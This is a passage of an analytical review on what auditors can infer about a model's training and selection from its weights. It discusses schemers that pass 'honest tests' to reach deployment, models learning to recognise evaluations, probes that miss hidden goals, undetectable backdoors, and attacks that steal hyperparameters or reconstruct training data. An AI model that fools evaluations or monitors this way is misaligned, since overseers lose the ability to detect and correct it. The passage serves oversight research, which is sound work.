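The margin between candidate models can be very small. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a choice between one late checkpoint and several averages of neighbouring checkpoints. An average of the last 13 ranked best overall, but the team kept the single checkpoint, which scored 77.39 on the English tests, against 77.28 for the average. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints over windows of three different lengths, testing all three averages and picking the best. The final base model was also an average. Averaging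 produces new weights, so an auditor might be able to recognise it, but the weights of the German and English model contain no trace of the 0.11-point difference on the English tests.

Companies also let the public judge finished models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there in one month before it released Llama 4. The site allowed a few favoured companies to do this and publish only their best score.

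Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. In 2025, some expert testers at OpenAI thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the formal evaluations and the trials with users were positive. OpenAI released the update, withdrew it because it was sycophantic, and later called the release the wrong decision. The update's weights would have been the same if OpenAI had listened to the testers and not released it.

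### How much equally good models differ

Choosing among models with equal test scores matters only if they differ in some other way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

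They also made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, by combining five pretraining seeds with 20 fine-tuning seeds each. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they checked whether each version rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although all of them did about equally well at the task. Someone choosing among the 100 versions could therefore have picked a strongly or a weakly stereotyped model with almost no loss of accuracy.

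More recent studies find the same thing in individual decisions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On a set of yes/no questions, accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a point of 85 per cent, but pairs of runs disagreed on about 5 per cent of the answers on average. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that, among 1,500 medical models, equally good ones give some patients conflicting predictions.

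Safety can also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with two seeds each. Two of the models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one.

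Whether a model was misaligned also depended on which checkpoint was kept. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared after step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93 per cent of the coding skill. Across the seven affected runs, the share learned by that point averaged 93 per cent and was never below 75. One developer might keep the step 8 checkpoint because it passed a test for misalignment, and another because its coding score had nearly levelled off. Both would release the same weights, though only the first would have selected them for safety.

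### A firm with 32 models

Suppose a firm trains 32 shopping assistants with the same data and objective but different seeds. All are equally accurate, but they differ in how often they recommend the firm's own products when a competitor's product is just as good. The firm releases the one that does this most often, which came from seed 17. The training objective did not refer to the firm's products. An honest firm that trained only one model, with the same set-up, and happened to use seed 17 would have released identical weights. An auditor who fully understood these weights could find the preference and explain how it works, but would find nothing in them about the other 31 models.

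The file is still some evidence of selection, because an honest firm would seldom get such a partial model. To measure this evidence, let F be the model's quantile, meaning the share of honest runs that favour the firm's products less than this model does. If a firm trains N models independently, the probability that all of them lie below quantile F is F^N. The derivative gives the density of the most partial one:

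density of the best of N = N·F^(N−1)

For a single random run, the density is 1 at every quantile. So N·F^(N−1) is also the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the firm selected its model this way. F is at most 1, so the factor is at most N. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the firm did so, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Quantile F | Factor for N = 32 | Suspicion afterwards |
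| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 23 | 72% |
| 1 | 32 | 78% |

Even the most biased model that honest training could produce only raises the odds to 32 to 9, or 78 per cent. Better interpretability tools would not help, because the calculation already assumes the auditor knows the complete file. The limit exists because each of the 32 candidates comes from an ordinary training run, so any given file had at most 32 chances to turn up instead of one. If the firm had instead rewarded the model for recommending its products, the optimizer could have produced weights that honest training would practically never reach. Such weights could be far stronger evidence, with no fixed limit.

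An auditor may know only that a strong preference for the firm's products appears in 1 honest run in 32. A firm that trains 32 models and wants this trait has a probability of 1 − (31/32)³², or about 0.64, of finding it in at least one. The released model is therefore about 20 times as likely to have the trait if the firm selected for it (0.64 divided by 1/32), which raises the auditor's suspicion of selection from 10 to 69 per cent. If the firm releases two independently trained models and both have the trait, the factor of 20 applies twice and the suspicion rises to 98 per cent. This assumes that the firm selects either both times or never, and that the models share no innocent cause of the trait, such as training data full of the firm's own advertising.

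Outsiders rarely know the value of N, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants there could have been before a company's lead on a leaderboard stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, since a near-copy of an existing model has little chance of scoring better. In the paper's illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Likewise, if the firm made its 32 assistants by fine-tuning a single pretrained model, the factor would still be at most 32 but would often be lower than the table suggests.

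### The base rate comes from other runs

The auditor can't find F by reading the released model, because F depends on the population of runs that the model came from. Suppose the assistant recommends the firm's product in exactly 60 per cent of evenly matched cases. If honest runs hardly ever go above 58 per cent, F is close to 1 and the suspicion rises to almost 78 per cent. If half of all honest runs go above 60 per cent, F is 0.5 and the factor is about 1 in 67 million, so the firm almost certainly didn't pick the most partial of 32. The file and the auditor's reading of it are the same in both cases.

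The auditor could estimate the base rate by retraining with new seeds or by examining the runs that the firm discarded. A rare trait requires many runs. If 1 honest run in 32 has the trait, an auditor who trains 32 models still has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it. Small models would take less compute to retrain, but they may vary more or less between seeds than large ones do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' predictions did not.

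The auditor must also decide what counts as an honest run. A firm that tried ten step sizes had more varied models to choose from than a firm that changed only the seed, and nobody else might have tried some of those step sizes.

### Picking a model that will pass an audit

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how often someone could reverse a person's decision by deliberately choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy. For each of four datasets, they first ran a standard search for the best model, as an analyst with no stake in the outcome would. They then trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset, varying the seeds, settings, data preparation and model type. They counted the people for whom at least one model reversed the original decision while scoring within 1 per cent of the standard model.

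| Prediction | People whose decision could be reversed | After checks on several measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether applicants for a credit line will repay (HELOC) | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Whether defendants will be rearrested (COMPAS) | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 (Adult) | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Whether loan applicants have good credit (German credit) | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The middle column measures accuracy only by the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For the last column, a model also had to pass other accuracy tests and treat different groups about as evenly as the standard model. Reversing one person's decision may take a different model than reversing another's, so a firm might not be able to reverse all these decisions at once. A firm in a dispute with a single customer would need to reverse only one.

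A single choice of model can also shift an average. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. Their standard model put the share at 32 per cent, but models with nearly the same accuracy gave shares from −11 to 48 per cent. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions could choose a model from the lower end of that range.

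An auditor with the data and code for the chosen model could retrain it and get the same result, which might seem to confirm that the firm had acted properly. Chou and colleagues conclude that only a plan registered before training would expose the choice. They contrast choosing among finished models with editing a model's parameters directly. Editing can reverse almost any single decision, but an auditor with the code would notice it.

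A model's hidden purpose can be present in its weights but too hard to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves for two classes of model, random Fourier feature models and random networks with one hidden layer, that no efficient method can detect such a purpose even from all the weights. The proof for Fourier feature models assumes that certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and the proof for one-hidden-layer networks assumes the same of the planted clique problem.

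### Testing, changing the training and testing again

Developers often choose among models by testing them on *held-out evaluations*, which the optimizer never trains on. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce a model with the motives the developers intended. Of these 20 models, 18 pass a test, as do 24 of the other 80. If developers keep training models by the same method until one passes, the chance that it has the intended motives is 18 in 42, or 43 per cent. If they had instead used the test as a reward, models without those motives might also have learned to pass it, and the chance could have stayed near 20 per cent. Choosing models by a test is therefore quite different from training on it, even though the test is part of the selection criterion in both cases.

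Some bad motives are more likely to survive such choices than others. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward should accept, revealing its motive, but a schemer that wants to reach deployment has a reason to refuse. If the developers reject every model that accepts, they remove the reward-seekers but may keep competent schemers along with well-meaning models.

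In practice, developers who see a bad result also change the data or the reward before they train again. A held-out evaluation can then affect the weights through these changes. After enough rounds, the model may learn to behave well in evaluations rather than in general, or get better at recognising evaluations. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The limit of N no longer applies in its simple form after such changes, because the later runs may come from a setup that an honest firm would rarely use. Yang and Chen's guarantees likewise exclude variants that developers create in response to benchmark results. Repeated revision may therefore leave stronger evidence than a choice among 32 seeds. For example, an auditor might find a component that responds only to prompts that look like tests. But the revised training would have produced this component,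 and developers who made the same revisions for another reason would have ended up with the same weights.

### Selecting by what interpretability tools find

Developers can also use interpretability tools to decide which models to keep. Mallen and Shlegeris see an advantage in this because a model has less deliberate control over how its internal activity looks than over what it does. But the tools can be wrong, and using their readings to choose models makes those readings part of the selection criterion.

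Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and that a probe detects it in 8 of them and raises a false alarm for 9 of the other 90. If the developers discard all 17 flagged models, 2 of the remaining 83 have the hidden goal. Screening has reduced the chance that a randomly chosen model has it from 10 to 2.4 per cent. But an outside auditor who runs the same probe on the released model will learn nothing more, because every model the developers kept passes it. The auditor would need a different method to find the 2 models that the probe missed. In Sober's terms, the developers selected *for* a clean reading, and this was selection *of* models without the hidden goal only to the extent that the probe was right.

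Keeping whichever model is easiest to understand would also be risky. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight small language models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five trained normally, with perplexities (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three failed, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Collapsed models of this kind appeared more legible, in that their units' parameters better indicated which inputs activated them. A developer who selected for legibility alone could have kept one of the failures, and an auditor who saw only that model would overestimate how readable the training method's networks usually are.

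## What a full reading would contain, and why similar structures arise under different objectives

The argument that a mechanism does not determine its selection criterion assumes the auditor has a complete mechanism, as if every network had exactly one that could be written down. A list of the weights is complete in a trivial sense, since it determines every output, but it explains very little. Researchers want a shorter description that gives an algorithm and shows where in the network each step takes place. Even a network with six hidden neurons can have thousands of such explanations.

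### One network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in interpretability rule out all but one explanation. They trained very small networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

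One way to explain such a network is to find a circuit that performs the task and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues called a circuit perfect if it still gave every right answer after they deleted the rest of the network. They accepted an interpretation of a circuit if each neuron behaved consistently as some logic gate, such as AND or OR. The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

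Another way is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps. To test for each algorithm, the researchers used a form of patching. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change to the neurons that supposedly carry it, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 places.

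Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Exactly one placement of an algorithm passed in fewer than 2 per cent of the networks, and no network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

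These counts overstate the disagreement for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. The 85 circuits must also overlap a good deal, because the network has just six hidden neurons. And the network computes XOR according to all of the explanations, so the ambiguity wouldn't matter to an auditor who only wanted to know which function it had learned. It matters to an auditor who infers the algorithm's history from the algorithm itself, for example by claiming that training must have rewarded detecting "both". The tests don't establish that the network detects "both" at any point.

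Méloux and colleagues do not require an explanation to be unique. If people only need to predict and control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. If people want to understand the network, the current criteria are too weak, and choosing the simplest candidate helps little when a completely different one has only one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for all of a network's activity, justify whatever they leave out and pass several kinds of test. They also accept that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

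Looser methods can produce an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of statistical comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Nothing has selected such a network for its behaviour, so a plausible explanation can't count as evidence of selection unless it explains the trained network better than a random one.

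### How complete present readings are

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a set of networks from the Alignment Research Center with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have not fully understood a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, despite substantial effort.

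The adder has only about 226,000 weights and a well-known explanation, but Hilton uses a stricter standard. On this view, an explanation is a way to calculate how well a model performs by reasoning from its structure, without running it on examples. It is complete if the surprise it leaves about the model's performance is no greater than the amount of optimization used to select the model, with both measured in bits. For example, keeping the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A full explanation of that network could then leave up to 10 bits of its good performance looking like luck.

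The standard is hard for an auditor to apply because it assumes the loss is known. The auditor could test the model on several candidate losses to see which it does surprisingly well on, and this would rule out many. But the test would not distinguish between two losses that favour the same behaviour throughout the training data, such as one based on touching the coin and one based on reaching the right-hand wall in CoinRun.

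No one has a reading this complete for a large language model, and two leading teams no longer treat it as their main aim. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to work mostly towards "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and the company needs explanations of misbehaviour now. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internal activity more urgent. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) announced a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind.

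The tools researchers now use on large models more often describe a model's state at one moment than its mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a snapshot of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be true. The descriptions were still informative enough to show, for instance, that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. Lindsey reports that such tools are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

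Some researchers think much fuller readings are possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable one at a time, even in models with trillions of weights. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If this holds widely, auditors will soon recognise many parts of the models they examine, but they will still have to work out what each part indicates about training.

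### Edge detectors and photographs

Many vision systems contain units that respond to a short edge at a particular place and angle. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain do this too. The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field obtained filters of this kind from an objective that has nothing to do with recognising objects. It asks for a set of filters φᵢ that can rebuild any small patch *x* of a natural image with as little activity as possible:

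minimise ‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the activity of filter *i*, and λ sets how strongly activity is penalised. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) count this among the famous results of theoretical neuroscience. Image classifiers commonly develop similar filters in their first layer, although their loss only penalises wrong labels.

An auditor who finds edge detectors therefore can't tell whether the network learned to label images or to compress them. But the filters do indicate what kind of data it saw. Photographs are full of outlines, while a network trained only on images of pure static would have no outlines to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that edge detectors appear in 95 per cent of networks trained on photographs, under either objective, and in 1 per cent of networks trained on other data. By Bayes' rule, finding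 them leaves the odds of labelling against compression unchanged, because 95/95 is 1, but multiplies the odds of photographs against other data by 95.

When a structure appears under many objectives, that convergence makes it poor evidence about the objective but good evidence about whatever the training runs had in common, which is usually the data or the environment. This inference holds only if the structure appears reliably, which researchers have found surprisingly hard to establish for grid cells.

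### Grid cells and the format of the answer

When a rat walks around a room, a grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires at points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists associate these cells with *path integration*, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups trained artificial networks on path integration, found units with grid-like responses, and took this as evidence that the brain's grid cells exist for the same task.

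Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this inference in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal in a 2.2-metre-square arena from its starting position and velocity. They varied the architecture, optimizer, seed and other settings, focusing on settings close to those that had produced grids before. They counted a network as successful if its average error was under 10 centimetres. Their test for grids was lenient, requiring only one unit with a high enough score. Most networks learned to track position, but few had even one grid-like unit.

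The format in which the network had to report its position mattered most. Networks that reported plain coordinates did not develop grids. Other networks had many output units, each of which had to become active around its own spot in the arena, like the *place cells* in the hippocampus. These networks did not develop grids either if the activity simply faded with distance from the spot. Grids appeared only when each spot had a ring of inhibition around it and the activity curve had a rather specific shape. Real place cells have no such ring. The width of the spots also determined the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the outputs more realistic, with several spots per unit and a range of widths, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grids disappeared.

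Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one cannot infer the brain's objective from a match between a trained network and the brain, because many losses can have the same minimum. One also can't infer the solution from the loss, which may have many minima. Their experiment suggests that an auditor could infer a little more than this. The output format is part of the training objective, since the loss compares the network's outputs with targets in that format. A grid in one of these networks would thus have been fairly good evidence about one part of the objective, the shape of the target curves, which earlier papers had treated as a technical detail. An auditor who inferred from the grid that the network was trained for navigation would have overlooked this.

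Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like units even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. Such reports depend on a good test for grids. Dorrell and Whittington mention concerns that the supposed grid cells in one early and influential network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

### What the finer structure of a grid reveals

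Dorrell and Whittington think that grid cells do point to an objective, if we look at more than their hexagonal patterns. Grid cells in the brain come in a few groups called *modules*. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, and differ only in where those lattices sit on the floor. Optimizing only for an efficient code of the animal's position can produce hexagonal lattices, but some are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others. When researchers add path integration to the objective, the lattices all have the same orientation.

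The lattices of the cells in a module are aligned, so if one cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to become active is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north. This holds at every point on the lattice, so a single rule can update the encoded position everywhere. But the arrangement is inefficient for representing position alone, because two places at matching points on one cell's lattice produce the same activity in every other cell in the module. Rotating the lattices relative to one another would help to distinguish those places. Aligned lattices are therefore hard to explain unless something favoured easy updating.

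The number of modules provides further evidence. Dorrell and Whittington calculate which code is best under four objectives when neurons are scarce. The objectives differ in whether they require path integration and in how they measure the code's quality. A linear measure keeps rewarding the code for separating places that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear one rewards only the separation of places that are still easy to confuse.

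| Measure of quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Place cells, each active in one spot | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells active in several scattered spots | Several modules of grid cells |

If these four were the only candidates, an observer who found several aligned modules could identify the objective, but one who found place cells could not, because place cells are the best code under all four when there are more neurons than places to distinguish. Whether the code reveals the objective can therefore depend on how many neurons the network has. All four calculations assume that activity can't be negative, as in real neurons, and the table might be different for a network without this restriction.

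A familiar structure may also lack the function its appearance suggests. Some artificial networks that develop grid cells during path integration can still path-integrate without them. Dorrell and Whittington explain that other units do the path integration, each tracking movement along one direction and responding in parallel bands across the floor. The part of the loss that favours grids then leads the network to form them from these bands. Mice with disrupted grid cells, by contrast, are worse at path integration. An auditor who assumed that the grids in such an artificial network tracked position would have misread the mechanism as well as how it arose, and could have found the mistake by ablating the grid cells.

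### One task, two ways of adding

The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied all added in the same way but used different frequencies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that the method can differ as well. It calls their method Clock, because adding two angles is like moving a hand around a clock face. Other networks trained on modular addition tend to use a different method, which it calls Pizza.

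An ordinary clock, where 8 + 6 makes 2, can illustrate both methods. The Clock method adds the angles of the two numbers, 240° + 180° = 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the straight line between 8 and 6, which lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint is 1 itself, at 30°. These two directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as are the midpoints of all other pairs that make 2. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, and together the lines cut the clock face into slices. To find the answer, the network only has to recognise which line a midpoint is on.

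This fails for 12 and 6, whose halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. In addition modulo 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but 0 and 56 come close at frequency 1. Their halfway point is only 1.4% of the way from the centre to the edge, so the signal is very weak. At frequency 2, the same two numbers nearly coincide, so their halfway point is close to the edge. A network can therefore use other frequencies to make up for the gaps at one, and *The Clock and the Pizza* finds that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel.

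The networks switch abruptly between the two methods as their width and attention strength change. An auditor who finds the Pizza method therefore learns something about the architecture, which anyone with the weights can already see. The method is not evidence of a different task or loss.

Whether Clock and Pizza count as two algorithms depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that both start by arranging the numbers on circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a number be recovered from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency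 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.93. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to numbers roughly 4 apart. Groups with other frequencies have other spacings, and only the right answer fits them all. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network.

At this more abstract level, the networks share a structure that is good evidence of the task. The lower-level differences reflect width, attention and random starting weights. An auditor who wants to infer something about training therefore has to decide which level is relevant to the question, and a detail that looks informative may only reflect the random seed.

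### Theorems that would run from structure to selection

Some alignment researchers hope to find better support for such inferences in *selection theorems*, which would state what structure training tends to produce across a broad class of environments and architectures. If researchers found a certain filter in a network, they could use such a theorem to infer which feature of the data had favoured it. They could also predict that other networks trained on similar data would contain a counterpart, and know roughly what to look for, even in a new architecture. At present, researchers have to redo much of the work of interpreting a network when a new kind of network arrives.

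The hope rests partly on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the conjecture that many different kinds of learning system develop roughly the same internal summaries of the world. Schaeffer and colleagues accept something similar for simple cases. They write that any network that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will form some representation of round red objects. But they don't expect different networks to divide that representation among individual units in the same way, because there are many ways to spread the same few variables over a large number of neurons.

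A theorem that training on photographs produces edge detectors would not by itself justify the backward step from edge detectors to photographs, since other data might produce them too. The backward step also requires knowing that the structure is absent, or at least rare, without the supposed cause. In the example with invented numbers, the factor of 95 depended as much on the 1 per cent as on the 95 per cent.

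Researchers have proved results of roughly this form for narrow settings. Dorrell and Whittington describe a proof by Sengupta and colleagues that place cells are the best code for positions on a ring, among other spaces, when the number of neurons is unlimited, activity can't be negative and nearby positions count as similar. They also describe a result that a code can contain only a small number of waves, the building blocks of a grid, if each movement has its own fixed matrix that updates the animal's position wherever the animal is. For modular addition, He and colleagues proved which of the competing frequencies comes to dominate each neuron. None of these results covers language models, and none would let an auditor infer from a language model's circuit the data or reward that had favoured it.

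Theorems about the best possible code also do not establish what an optimizer will find. An earlier mathematical analysis had predicted that a range of target curves would lead to grids, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested it by training networks inside and outside that range. No lattices appeared outside the range, as predicted, but most networks inside it also failed to form grids, when nearly all should have. In a dense search of 1,086 runs with the most promising curves, only one run scored better than the earlier grid-forming networks, and two runs with the same settings but different seeds did poorly.

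The analysis failed as a forecast of what training would produce. It would still have been quite useful to an auditor, because grids appeared only inside the range, so a network with a clear grid almost certainly had target curves from that range. A necessary condition for a structure is more useful than a sufficient one for inferring how a network was trained.

Even with an ideal selection theorem, an auditor could recover only the pressures that acted on the weights. In CoinRun, the auditor could infer that the training levels had a coin at the right-hand end, but not what reward the engineers wrote.

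## When weights do reveal how they were trained

An auditor can sometimes calculate facts about training from the weights, without a theorem about which structures training produces. If training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the objective further, the gradient of the objective is zero. This condition, called *stationarity*, gives one equation per weight, relating the weights, the training data and the objective. An auditor who has the weights and knows either the data or the objective can sometimes work out part of the other.

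### A penalty worked out from one weight

Ridge regression shows how this works with a single weight. It fits a line y = wx to some data while discouraging a steep slope, by minimising

Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which plays a similar role to weight decay in the adder. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

Suppose the finished model has *w* = 2, and it was trained on a single example, *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. Then Σxy = 12 and Σx² = 4, so 2 = 12/(4 + λ) and the penalty λ must be 2. Without a penalty, *w* would have been 3.

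An auditor who doesn't have the data can't do this calculation, or even tell from the weight alone whether there was a penalty. Two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), have Σxy = 10 and Σx² = 5, so they give the same weight of 2 with no penalty (λ = 0).

The auditor also has to know what form the penalty took. *Lasso* regression uses μ|w| in place of λw². In the original example, setting the derivative to zero gives 2(4 × 2 − 12) + μ = 0, so a lasso penalty with μ = 8 also explains the weight. With more weights, the auditor could usually tell the two penalties apart, because a ridge penalty pulls a weight of 2 towards zero twice as hard as a weight of 1, while a lasso penalty pulls both equally hard. At the minimum, these pulls must balance the gradient of the loss, which the auditor can compute from the data. The overall scale of the objective would remain unknown, because a gradient of zero stays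 zero when the objective is doubled.

### Stealing a hyperparameter

*Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) turned this calculation into an attack on companies that train models for customers. A *hyperparameter* such as λ is a setting that the optimizer doesn't learn. Companies often find a good value by training many times and comparing the results on held-out data, which is expensive. A customer could pay for this search on a small sample of the data, calculate λ from the resulting model, and use that value to train on the full dataset.

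For a model with many weights, let **b** be the gradient of the loss and **a** the gradient of the penalty, each with one entry per weight. Stationarity requires **b** + λ**a** = 0. This is a long list of equations with only one unknown, and the value of λ that fits them best is

λ̂ = −(**a** · **b**) / (**a** · **a**)

Wang and Gong proved that the estimate is exact if the weights are at a minimum. Close to a minimum, the error grows in proportion to the distance from it. They tested the attack on six datasets with values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. For regression methods, the estimates were within 0.01 per cent of the true value. The attack also worked on three-layer neural networks, though the estimates were less precise than for ridge regression, whose minimum has an exact formula. Rounding the weights made the estimates worse, but for lasso the error stayed around 0.1 per cent even when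 the weights were rounded to one decimal place.

The attack recovers the strength of a penalty, and it assumes the attacker knows the training data, the loss and the form of the penalty. It would be hard to use on a large language model, because few outsiders have the data and developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. It also doesn't recover why the company chose λ. The comparison on held-out data was part of the selection criterion, and the equations give only the λ that resulted from it.

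Checking for stationarity wouldn't settle the CoinRun question either, even for an auditor who had all the training levels. The two candidate rewards are identical on those levels, so if the gradient is zero under one, it is also zero under the other.

### Reconstructing training examples

The same equations can yield the data if the auditor assumes the objective. For ridge regression, stationarity can also take the form

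w = (1/λ) Σ x(y − wx)

The weight is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each training example. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) uses a similar equation to recover training images from binary classifiers.

Their method relies on a theorem about what happens if training continues after a classifier gets every example right. The optimizer can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, so the weights never settle, but their direction does. After rescaling, they satisfy the stationarity conditions of a different problem, which is to find the smallest weights that classify every example with some room to spare:

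minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example *i*

Here Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the network's score for image xᵢ, and the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. One of the conditions is

θ = Σ cᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where the gradient is with respect to the weights and the coefficients cᵢ are zero or positive. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and coefficients that make the right-hand side match it. According to *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), the attacker doesn't need to know the number of training images. It is enough to search for more than twice as many, with equal numbers for each label. The attack recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images.

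Only examples *on the margin*, those where yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1, can have a coefficient above zero. Suppose a classifier with one weight *w* gives each number *x* the score *wx* and trains on positive examples at 2 and 5 and a negative example at −4. The smallest weight that meets the constraints is 0.5, which gives the example at 2 a score of exactly 1, and the equation becomes 0.5 = 0.25 × 2. The example at 5 could have been at 50 without changing the weight, so nobody could recover its position from the weight.

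Even the example at 2 isn't certain, because a negative example at −2 would have produced the same weight. A positive example at 10 would also satisfy the equation, since 0.5 = 0.05 × 10, although it would not be on the margin. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) points out that the original attack doesn't use all of the theorem's constraints. The paper defines a *KKT set* as any set of inputs that satisfies the attack's equation, and the true training set is one of them. An attacker who finds several such sets needs other information to choose between them, such as what photographs look like.

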